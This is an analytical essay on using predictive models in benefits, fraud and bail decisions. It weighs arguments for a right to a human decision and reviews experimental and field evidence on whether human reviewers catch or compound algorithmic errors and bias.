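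The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now extending machine learning to a larger programme. In Targeted Case Reviews, officials re-examine the claims of people who already receive Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a 2026 trial in which a model helps choose which claims to review. The department says that staff will make every decision, and it keeps some of the model's criteria secret so that fraudsters cannot exploit them. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. If the new model did much better than that, it would spare many people an unnecessary review.

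The possible harm grows with the size of the programme. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) says that millions of claimants will be reviewed in the coming years. *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023) warned that at this scale any flaw in the process would affect many people. It also noted that claimants can be referred for suspected fraud just because they didn't reply. Someone flagged in error who is ill and doesn't open the letter could therefore become a fraud suspect.

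### What a case reviewer can see

A case reviewer is most useful when the record lacks a fact that the reviewer can still obtain. Most false positives in fraud detection result from such gaps. A reviewer with enough time to make phone calls can clear many of the 4,900 honest claimants in the base-rate example, however low the odds that a flagged claimant committed fraud.

The reviewer sees none of the 200 frauds that the model missed unless the agency also sends some low-scoring claims for review, as the Department for Work and Pensions does with its control group.

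A bias against a group is almost impossible to see in single files, because each wrong flag looks like an ordinary mistake. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of men and 24.4% of women, so that women are wrongly flagged 22% more often, as in Amsterdam. A caseworker who handles 50 applications from each sex would expect about 10 wrong flags for men and 12 for women, and chance alone often produces a larger difference. The gap would reach twice its standard error, the usual test for ruling out chance, only after about 700 applications from each sex. By that test, Amsterdam's pilot was barely large enough to reveal the bias.

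Even with complete counts, analysts still need to decide what fairness means. According to Amsterdam's data, the first Smart Check model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. Among the applicants it flagged, however, its flags were wrong for 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and against Dutch applicants by the second. When groups differ in how often they actually need investigation, reducing one gap tends to widen the other. Amsterdam chose the first measure to spread needless investigations evenly, a choice no caseworker could have made while reading a file.

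Proxy labels are even harder to notice when reviewing a single case. A reviewer who is too harsh on some group will refuse more of its requests, the agency will record the model's flags on those requests as correct, and the next model will rate the group as riskier. More of the same review only adds to the faulty records. To find the error, the agency needs an independent check of a random sample of cases.

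A reviewer can sometimes detect changed conditions and repeated errors by comparing cases. They can learn little from one strange flag, but ten in a week for the same odd reason may suggest that something has broken. If the reviewer can report this to someone with the power to change the model, one report can protect thousands of people. Otherwise the reviewer will keep overriding the same mistake, and only for the people whose files they happen to review.

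Sargeant and colleagues warn that model predictions tend to be least certain for groups under-represented in the data. If an agency tried to save reviewers' time by sending them only the uncertain cases, members of those groups would wait longer and depend more on which official they got, and again the pattern would show only in the totals.

One weakness of aggregate checks is that they come late. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". Amsterdam tried to avoid this by testing on past applications first. The reweighted model passed, but a new bias appeared when the city used it on people waiting for a decision.

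## Is a person owed a human decision even if the machine is more accurate?

Suppose an agency fixes all these faults, and its model makes fewer mistakes than its officials. Some legal scholars think the state would still owe certain people a human decision. They argue that a model treats people as members of a group, that people must be able to challenge a decision, that someone has to answer for it, and that only those who could face judgment themselves should judge others. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines several such arguments and finds that none justifies a general right to a human decision. He thinks people should have a right to a good machine decision instead.

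### A late claim with an unusual excuse

Daniel, another invented claimant, has lost his job and qualifies for a benefit that people must claim within a month. He claims seven weeks late. The regulations allow a late claim if the claimant had "good cause" for the delay, but don't define the phrase. Daniel explains in a letter that his neighbour went into hospital and asked him to take in her three children without telling the authorities, because she was afraid of losing them. The claim form asks who lives with the claimant, so Daniel would have had to lie or break his promise to her. He waited to claim until she came home.

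The agency's model estimates the probability that an official would accept a late claim. It receives the length of the delay, the claimant's history and a code for the type of excuse, such as illness, bereavement or lost post. Daniel's code is "other". Officials accepted 12% of similar claims in the past, so the model gives his claim a score of 0.12, and the system refuses any claim that scores below 0.50.

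If a panel of senior officials rechecked 10,000 late claims and disagreed with the model on 600 and with ordinary officials on 1,000, the model would be more accurate, and giving everyone a human decision would mean 400 more mistakes. But "accurate" here can only mean that the model agrees with people whose judgment the agency trusts. This is a weaker measure than the one in the bail study, because no later event will show whether Daniel had good cause.

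### Individual justice

People who want human judgment in automated systems often assume that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. The argument has three premises:

- Some public decisions should depend on the merits of the particular case.
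- A fitted model can only apply to a new case what it has found in earlier ones.
- A person can judge a case without relying on such a generalisation.

If all three are true, a person needs to make those decisions. Green accepts this for decisions that involve ethical and contextual analysis, but agrees with Huq that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that courts have traditionally tried to understand the individual through careful evaluation, while a predictive algorithm's authority comes from knowledge of populations. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that relying on quantifiable data can change the nature of the decision. This happened in Daniel's case. Under the regulations, officials must decide whether he had good cause, but the model estimates how often they accepted claims with the same code.

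Huq replies that generalising about people is not always wrong. Governments require every driver to wear a seatbelt without studying each driver, and good human judgment also relies on generalisations. An official who doubts Daniel's story is probably thinking of other excuses she has heard. A model doesn't have to ignore individual facts either, since the agency could collect more of them.

However, Huq also describes a kind of decision for which statistics are a poor basis, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner is out and believes the screen is blue because of those odds. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have believed something different, but the owner would not. Daniel's 0.12 is like the owner's belief, because it would be the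 same if he had invented the children, while an official who phoned the neighbour would be in the friend's position.

Huq accepts that this difference matters when the state has to establish what someone did and hold them responsible for it, but not when the state makes a prediction. He thinks it matters mainly for deterrence, which is the state's concern and gives the individual no ground for complaint. This seems too narrow, because Daniel has his own interest in whether the answer depends on what he actually did, even if the agency does not want to deter anyone.

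The laptop example supports looking at Daniel's evidence, but it doesn't show that a human has to do it. Huq was writing before chatbots could read a letter like Daniel's and draft a reasoned answer. An agency that used one would get a response that depended on his story. Binns' conclusion therefore depends on the third premise, that people can do something other than generalise. An official can decide that no earlier claim is a useful guide to Daniel's, and then think about how much a promise to a frightened neighbour should count. But it is hard to prove that earlier cases didn't influence her answer, and a second official might answer differently, as the asylum judges did.

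### Reasons and the chance to object

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that when agencies turn legal rules into software, programmers inevitably alter the rules, and that the public, elected officials and the courts cannot review the changes. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), Citron and Ryan Calo report that programmers built wrong rules into American benefit systems, usually by mistake, and that the systems then cut or ended people's benefits without explanation. Some of those who lost their public health insurance had cancer, according to an extract on The Living Library. Review is even harder with a fitted model, which has no written rule to examine.

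The case for a human decision begins with due process, the principle that the state owes people notice of an important decision and a chance to object. That chance is worth little unless people know the reasons for the decision and someone can consider objections the agency did not expect. An automated system can respond only to objections its designers foresaw, so a person must be available to hear the others.

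Huq doubts that officials are any easier to understand than machines. Nobody can see into an official's mind, and courts often give no reason for refusing to hear an appeal. Software can also test which changes to a case would have produced a different result. But such a test might show that Daniel would have scored 0.71 if his code had been "illness". That would correctly explain the score but wouldn't help him, because his complaint is that the agency has no code for what happened.

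Huq takes more seriously the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when a conscientious employee looked into it. Huq answers that a right of appeal would also be open to people whom the machine had correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. Officials cannot easily tell the two groups apart, and wealth or education may predict who appeals better than the merits of the case do. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of rich parents who complain about grades that their children deserved.

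Suppose the model refuses 2,000 late claims, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 100 people wrongly refused, 40 appeal, and officials reverse 30 of those refusals. Another 400 people appeal although the model refused them correctly, and officials wrongly pay 40 of them. The officials decide 390 of the 440 appeals correctly, but the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 110.

Whether these appeals are a failure depends on how the agency weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the appeals have done more good than harm. Huq warns against treating wrongful payments as harmless, since the money could have gone to someone in need. That is plainly true when there is a fixed number of subsidised homes, but less so for a benefit that everyone who qualifies can claim.

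Huq cites American federal sentencing as evidence that human discretion can make a system worse. Judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple hand-written algorithm until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. Huq concedes that such differences alone do not prove that a system is flawed. Judges may have been responding to facts that the guidelines left out, although that would be an uncomfortable explanation for the racial disparities.

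He also points out that many laws leave nothing to argue about. If the regulations set a one-month deadline with no exceptions, Daniel's letter would be irrelevant whoever read it. Even when the law sets an open standard, officials tend to develop narrower rules after thousands of cases, such as that illness counts as good cause and a holiday does not. But those rules exist because an official once had to decide whether illness counted. If the model handles every late claim from now on, no official will decide whether a promise like Daniel's does.

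Frank Pasquale's *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* gives a reason to keep such questions open. Code is meant to remove the ambiguity and flexibility common in legal language, and past efforts to replace all open standards with fixed rules have failed. Huq agrees that human decisions can help the law develop, but he thinks other institutions could do that. For example, Daniel's agency could ask a committee to review unusual excuses once a year and issue new guidance, though Daniel would still need someone to apply it to his claim.

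People may also value being heard even if it doesn't change the result. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm and thought its decisions less fair and trustworthy than a human's. Huq, however, suspects that a claimant may find it more humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through his failings than to get an impersonal answer from a machine. Daniel might well feel this way, since he has to explain why he hid three children from the authorities.

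Citron does not propose that a person make every decision. Her remedy includes quality control much like what Huq wants, with officials investigating the system instead of waiting for claimants to prove it wrong.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Calo and Citron point out in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures give agencies power partly because of their officials' knowledge and abilities, and agencies are now handing that power to machines. One objection is that whoever uses public power must answer for it. This means explaining a decision and, if it was wrong, correcting it and accepting the consequences. A model cannot do this, because a court cannot cross-examine it and a minister cannot discipline it, so a person must make the decision.

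The conclusion does not follow, because people can answer for decisions they did not make. A minister, for example, answers to parliament for thousands of refusals she never saw. Huq adds that people choose a model's training data, design and purpose, so its output has human reasons behind it, although people settled them before the case arose. Daniel's agency could name the manager who chose the threshold of 0.50 and make her answer for every refusal below it.

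This would improve on many real systems, but it leaves part of Daniel's refusal unexplained. The manager can explain why the agency refuses claims that have a 12% chance of success, but not why keeping his promise was not good cause, because nobody has considered that question. By refusing him, the agency has in effect answered it. A flat deadline would avoid this problem, since the legislature would have decided that excuses do not count.

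Having an official sign the model's decisions does not necessarily fill the gap. An official who signs 300 refusals a day has given Daniel's promise no more thought than the manager did, and she may be blamed for a system she does not control. The responsibility argument supports having someone who has considered the open question and can change the answer.

### Judges who could be judged

A juror in a criminal trial could one day be a defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that this is one of the best reasons for keeping juries, although it is not the reason juries first arose. Their argument, applied to machines, is roughly this:

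- In a democracy, judging one another should be a form of self-rule.
- It is self-rule only if those who judge are also liable to judgment, and so can think "there but for the grace of God go I".
- A machine cannot go to prison or fall behind with the rent.
- Some judgments therefore belong to people, even if machines become better at them in every practical respect.

Half in jest, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

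Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, a judge who could never be poor might treat poor people harshly at no risk to himself, and making him subject to the same law restrains him. A machine has no wealth or rank to protect, so it may not need that restraint. But the people who commission the machine and set its threshold do have interests and may never need to claim a benefit, so role reversal might be a better test for them than for the machine.

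In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role reversal makes room for mercy, which they regard as essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. A defender of mercy could answer that a convicted person may have no right to mercy but still have a right to ask someone who can grant it.

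The role-reversal argument applies only weakly to Daniel's case. The regulations entitle him to the benefit if he had good cause, so he is not asking for mercy. The official who would decide his claim could in theory lose her job and claim the same benefit, but she is a salaried employee following guidance, unlike a juror, who is an ordinary citizen called by a court. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their central case, and their argument is weaker the further a decision is from condemning someone.

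### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. To a statistician, a model is well calibrated if about 12% of the claims it scores at 0.12 turn out to be good. Huq's right would also require the agency to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his view as a demand for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

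One advantage of this right is that a single successful lawsuit could force an agency to repair its model for everyone. But such a lawsuit would be hard to bring. Daniel cannot tell from one letter whether the model is well calibrated, and to find out he would need the agency's records and probably an expert. Huq doubts that scattered individuals can use a right to a human decision to challenge powerful institutions. The same doubt applies to his proposal, which may be why he expects regulators as well as courts to enforce it.

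Daniel could also lose under a model that meets Huq's standard. Of every 100 claims with his score, the agency correctly refuses 88 and wrongly refuses 12, and nothing in its data shows which 12. Huq says a mistake is not in itself a legal or moral wrong. Criminal courts, for example, convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which allows some wrongful convictions. But a criminal court hears the defendant first, while the model refused Daniel without considering what he wrote.

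Huq would probably not leave Daniel's claim to the model either. He considers welfare decisions generally suitable for machines, but he excludes decisions that require ethical judgment or involve nothing measurable to predict. Deciding whether there is "good cause" requires judging how much a promise should count. Huq and Binns can therefore agree that a person should decide this claim. But Huq's reason is a technical limit, which could disappear if machines became good at such judgments, while Binns regards human judgment as part of what individual justice requires.

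### Before the decision or on appeal

To have a chance to object, people usually need a human only after the decision. Daniel cannot argue with a refusal until he receives one, and an appeals official who reads his letter and has the power to pay him gives him that chance. Decisions without discretion need an appeal too, because an agency applying a fixed deadline can still wrongly refuse someone if it recorded the wrong date. But an appeal comes too late if the harm is already done. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited for a later one.

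An appeal can also give a claimant someone to hold responsible for the decision, as long as the agency names the person in charge of the model. If an official rules on Daniel's promise and publishes her reasons, she settles a question the regulations left open, and later claimants can rely on her ruling.

Individual justice matters only where the law leaves room for discretion. Where it does, an appeal is a poor substitute for an initial human decision, because it helps only those who appeal, and someone who has just spent seven weeks avoiding officials may not. The argument therefore supports having a person consider a claim before the agency refuses it. It gives little reason to have a person check approvals, because a claimant who has been paid has nothing more to ask for.

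The role-reversal argument also calls for a person to make the initial decision, because if people only heard appeals, the first judge would still be a machine. The argument is most persuasive for criminal verdicts. None of the four arguments applies when the state is not judging anyone. For example, residents of Flint, Michigan, were not owed a human decision about where to dig for defective water pipes. Huq reports that in 2018 the city gave in to public pressure and stopped using a highly effective model for finding them. People then chose where to dig and found far fewer defective pipes.

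In Daniel's agency, officials would need to read only the claims that don't fit the model's categories. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 late claims are coded "other", and 60 of these claimants have good cause in the panel's view. The model refuses all 500 and so makes 60 mistakes. Officials who read the letters might wrongly refuse 15 of the 60 and wrongly pay 85 of the other 440, a total of 100 mistakes. By Huq's count the officials would have done worse, but they would have paid 45 people with good cause, perhaps including Daniel, whom the model would have refused.

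## Do people catch a machine's mistakes in experiments?

Human review helps Daniel only if the person who reads his letter rejects the model's answer, and it helps Ruth only if the official who opens her file notices that the flag is wrong. Researchers test whether people notice such mistakes by giving them a task along with a machine's advice, some of which is wrong. On average, people with the advice do better than people without it. But when the machine is more accurate than the person, the two together tend to do worse than the machine alone.

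### Too much trust and too little

Green describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can cause. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it. An official who can see Ruth's flag makes this error if she refuses the advance even though a document in the file clears Ruth. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An official makes this error if he pays an unflagged claimant without noticing that the bank statement is forged. Errors of omission are harder for an agency to discover, because a fraudster who is paid does not appeal.

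Experience does not prevent automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, both beginners and veterans were significantly less accurate. Training can help, but Green reports that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine.

Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. People may prefer human judgment even when they have clear evidence that the machine is more accurate. Green and Chen (2019) note in *Disparate Interactions* that people also forgive a machine's errors less readily than another person's. An official who has seen the model flag an obviously honest pensioner may stop trusting any of its flags.

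According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), how much people rely on a machine depends on the type of task and the level of automation. Complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely on it too much, while being accountable to others for the decision makes them rely on it less. A growing backlog could therefore make a careful reviewer trust the machine too readily.

Reducing officials' overreliance on a model can make them too skeptical of it, and the reverse is also true. If a manager warns officials not to trust the model, they may follow its bad advice less often but reject its good advice more often. Before issuing such a warning, the agency would need to know which mistake its reviewers make more often.

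### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the machine did alone and how well the two did together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, which measure the difference that working together made.

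The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. People working with a machine did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would beat about 74% of people working alone. However, the pairs did worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

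The comparison with people alone matters if the law requires an official to decide and the agency is considering whether to give her a model. In that case, the agency can expect her to decide better with the model than without it. But if the agency could legally use the model alone and is considering whether to add a reviewer, it has to compare the decisions the model and reviewer make together to those the model makes alone.

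That second choice depends heavily on whether the person or the machine does better alone. The pairs beat both when people alone did better than the machine (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine when the machine alone did better (g = −0.54). This is a problem for human supervision, because agencies usually adopt a model because they believe it predicts better than their officials. Green argues that the official then has to check a system that outperforms her, which is harder than making the prediction herself.

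### Hotel reviews and bird pictures

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a machine that was right 73% of the time. In one task, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In another, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help, which was better than either the people or the machine did alone.

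Out of every 100 cases, the machine got 27 wrong in each task. To reach 90 correct answers on the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of those mistakes. On the hotel reviews, they introduced four more mistakes than they corrected.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They did not test this explanation, but simple arithmetic shows why the skill matters. Let a be the machine's accuracy in a yes-or-no decision, w the share of its wrong answers that a reviewer overrides and r the share of its right answers that she overrides. Then:

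accuracy with the reviewer = a + (1 − a)w − ar

The reviewer improves on the machine only if w/r is greater than a/(1 − a). If the machine is right 73% of the time, she must be more than 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely. A reviewer with the same w/r can therefore make decisions more accurate when the machine is poor but less accurate when it is good.

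Fraud flags are a special case because most of them may be wrong even when the model is useful. In the earlier base-rate example, 27% of flags were correct. An official who cleared every flagged claim without opening it would be right 73% of the time, but she would let through all the fraud the model caught. Accuracy is a poor measure of her work because it gives clearing a fraudulent claim the same weight as upholding a false flag.

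Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about bail and radiology, where rare errors can be extremely harmful. It may be worth including people there if they prevent some of those errors, even if the machine alone would be right more often.

### Other tasks and newer systems

Results also varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute almost 98% of the variation in their main result to something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular office. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, the pairs did worse than the better of the person or machine alone (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but this could be chance because there were only 34 effect sizes. Deciding whether to pay Ruth is a choice from a fixed set,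 so her case belongs with the tasks where pairs did worse.

In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance. Their results were slightly positive, but three experiments are too few to support a conclusion.

The studies end in mid-2023, and the loss may already have been shrinking by then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

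Their later work does not continue that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to −0.20.

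AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this second analysis. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and warn that the agents may have missed or misread studies. The analysis also excluded experiments with simple predictive models, so it is better evidence about an official who asks a chatbot to assess Daniel's letter than about one who sees Ruth's fraud score.

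### Predicting who will break bail

Green and Chen tested a risk score much closer to those that courts use. They took the records that Kleinberg and colleagues used for their 40-county simulation and selected the 47,141 black or white defendants whom a court had released. From these records they built a model that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be re-arrested before trial. The model used five facts: age, type of offence, and the defendant's earlier arrests, convictions and failures to appear.

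They then recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read descriptions of 25 defendants and estimated each one's risk in steps of 10%. The defendants all came from the same pool of 500, but only a randomly chosen group of participants saw the model's predictions.

Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. If a defendant kept to the terms, a prediction of 0% scored 1, 50% scored 0.75 and 100% scored 0. Participants earned more for higher scores. False positives are defendants who kept to the terms but whose predicted risk of breaking them was above 50%.

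| Who made the prediction | Average score | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the model | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The model's advice closed about 59% of the gap in average score between unaided people and the model. But 64% of the people who saw the advice did worse than the model, and only 24% did better. On average, their predictions moved 61% of the way from those of unaided participants to the model's.

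These scores are close to what someone could get by giving the same answer every time. Answering 50% for every defendant would score 0.75, almost as much as the unaided participants scored. In the full group of released defendants, 29.8% broke the terms, so always answering 30% would score about 0.79 if the 500 defendants were typical. That is roughly what people achieved with the model's help. The participants were checking a modest model on a question that nobody could answer well.

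The more confident participants were, the worse they tended to score, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw. This undermines a common defence of risk scores in court, that judges can tell when to disregard them.

How people used the score also depended on the defendant's race. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than unaided participants did, people moved 68% of the way towards its prediction for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it rated a defendant as less risky, they moved about equally far for both. People also predicted a higher risk than the model did in 30% of cases with black defendants and 22% of cases with white defendants.

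Green and Chen think part of the reason is double counting. Participants raised their predictions for defendants with more prior arrests and convictions, although the model's predictions already reflected these. Black defendants had more prior arrests and convictions on average. Once the analysis included such facts, race had no significant effect of its own on how participants departed from the model.

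Critics have good reason to doubt that judges would behave the same way. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that people on such websites are not representative of experts, and that they make predictions rather than the decisions experts make. The participants also had almost nothing to add to the model, because they saw only the five facts it used plus race and gender, and they couldn't question the defendant or phone a lawyer. An official who can ask Ruth for her tenancy agreement can get information that the participants couldn't.

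A risk score could also change how officials weigh risk against other considerations when they make real decisions. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail or sentencing decisions, and those who saw a risk score gave relatively more weight to risk. An official might therefore predict better with the model's help but still make a worse decision, because she neglects something the law requires her to consider.

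### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer might resist bad advice better if she formed her own view before seeing it. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this in a second experiment in 2019. They asked 1,156 people to predict whether defendants would break bail and 732 people to predict whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each person judged 40 cases under one of six conditions:

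- The baseline group saw only the description of the case.
- A second group also saw the model's prediction.
- A third group found the model's prediction already filled in and could change it.
- A fourth group made a prediction, then saw the model's and made another.
- A fifth group saw which facts had raised or lowered the model's prediction.
- A sixth group learned the true outcome after each case.

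People who made their own prediction before seeing the model's did best in both settings. But in every condition, participants failed to judge the model's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the model less when it performed worse. Going first seems to have improved their predictions on average without helping them tell good advice from bad.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged whether defendants were guilty and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgment. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, and the effect was larger when the advice came first.

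The MASAI trial used a similar safeguard by having radiologists read each image before they saw the software's marks. The British advances system never shows officials the score.

With this protection, an official has to decide Ruth's case from scratch before she sees the score, so the agency saves no time on that case. The agency would also have to stop her from looking at the score early when the queue is long. A person who has already committed to an answer may be slower to accept good advice, although in Green and Chen's experiment the benefit of deciding first evidently outweighed any such reluctance.

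### Feedback and explanations

People might also get better at spotting errors with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that most experiments give participants no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten of the studies gave such feedback.

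The pairs tended to do worse than the better of the two alone in studies without feedback (g = −0.17) and slightly better in studies with it (g = 0.12), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies that explained the machine's advice. In those studies, the pairs clearly did worse without feedback (g = −0.31) and seemed to do better with it (g = 0.30), though the second figure is based on only 24 effect sizes.

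Berger and colleagues concede that these comparisons are between different studies, as none of the 74 papers varied feedback within a single experiment. Green and Chen did so in 2019, before the period the meta-analysis covers, and feedback was the only one of their five forms of help that did not reliably improve on the baseline. Forty cases may be too few to learn from when outcomes are so unpredictable. A participant learns very little when a defendant who seemed dangerous behaves well, because the model's 60% risk estimate may still have been right.

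Officials learn even less from their cases. A judge may wait months to find out whether a defendant returned to court, and never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. If an official wrongly refuses Ruth and she doesn't appeal, the official will keep thinking the flag was correct. Berger and colleagues accept that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. An agency that wanted officials to learn would probably have to create the feedback itself, for example by investigating some cases thoroughly and showing officials the results.

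The evidence on explanations is also mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the machine's advice made no significant difference. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from generative AI when it came with explanations, but their analysis did not correct for the number of factors tested. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of explainable AI, or XAI, found that explanations added little to the benefit of the advice itself. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

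Explanations can even do harm. Green cites experiments in which explanations, including some unconnected to how the model worked, made people trust wrong recommendations more. In Ruth's case, the official might learn from an explanation that Ruth's address raised her score. That would help if the address was out of date and the official checked it, but otherwise the official might just treat the address as a reason to refuse.

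### Advice that discriminates

If a model is poor at detecting its own bias, people could compensate by rejecting its discriminatory advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) tested this with 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, who made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

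These participants had relevant jobs, so their results are harder to dismiss than those of people recruited through a task website. But they worked in companies, and public officials have different duties.

Public officials appeared to do somewhat better in a Dutch study. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from other sources. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias.

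This result is consistent with the experiment with radiologists, because the two studies tested different things. The radiologists did worse when the machine was wrong, which shows that bad advice misled them. The Dutch result shows only that people trusted a machine no more than they trusted a human expert. An official who believes every confident adviser would also trust the two equally, and would still refuse Ruth if the machine advised it.

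Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. They found it in their second experiment, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. They did not find it among the civil servants, who took part shortly after the childcare benefits affair had made discrimination by Dutch authorities a national scandal. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to biased advice. If so, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal, and officials in other countries may never have had it.

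## What happened when agencies kept or removed human judgment?

Unlike most participants in experiments, officials at work can check other records, make phone calls and draw on years of practice. They also have to deal with backlogs and answer to managers. Studies of real agencies show how officials use machine advice under these conditions, although researchers often can't tell which individual decisions were right.

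### A faulty score at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who suspect child abuse or neglect can phone a hotline, and a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The county's records hold hundreds of facts about the families, too many to weigh systematically for every call. In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these records into a risk score from 1 to 20.

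One model estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score from either model for any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn the case down.

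The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used this error to test whether workers follow wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen up to December 2017. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

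Workers coped well with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, but in only about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgment. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

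Workers found false alarms harder to resist. They ordered an investigation in 57% of the cases that the tool had labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases labelled mandatory. They also rejected many correct labels, though "correct" here means only that the tool had calculated the score properly. A worker could still have a good reason not to investigate, for example if an investigator had just visited the family.

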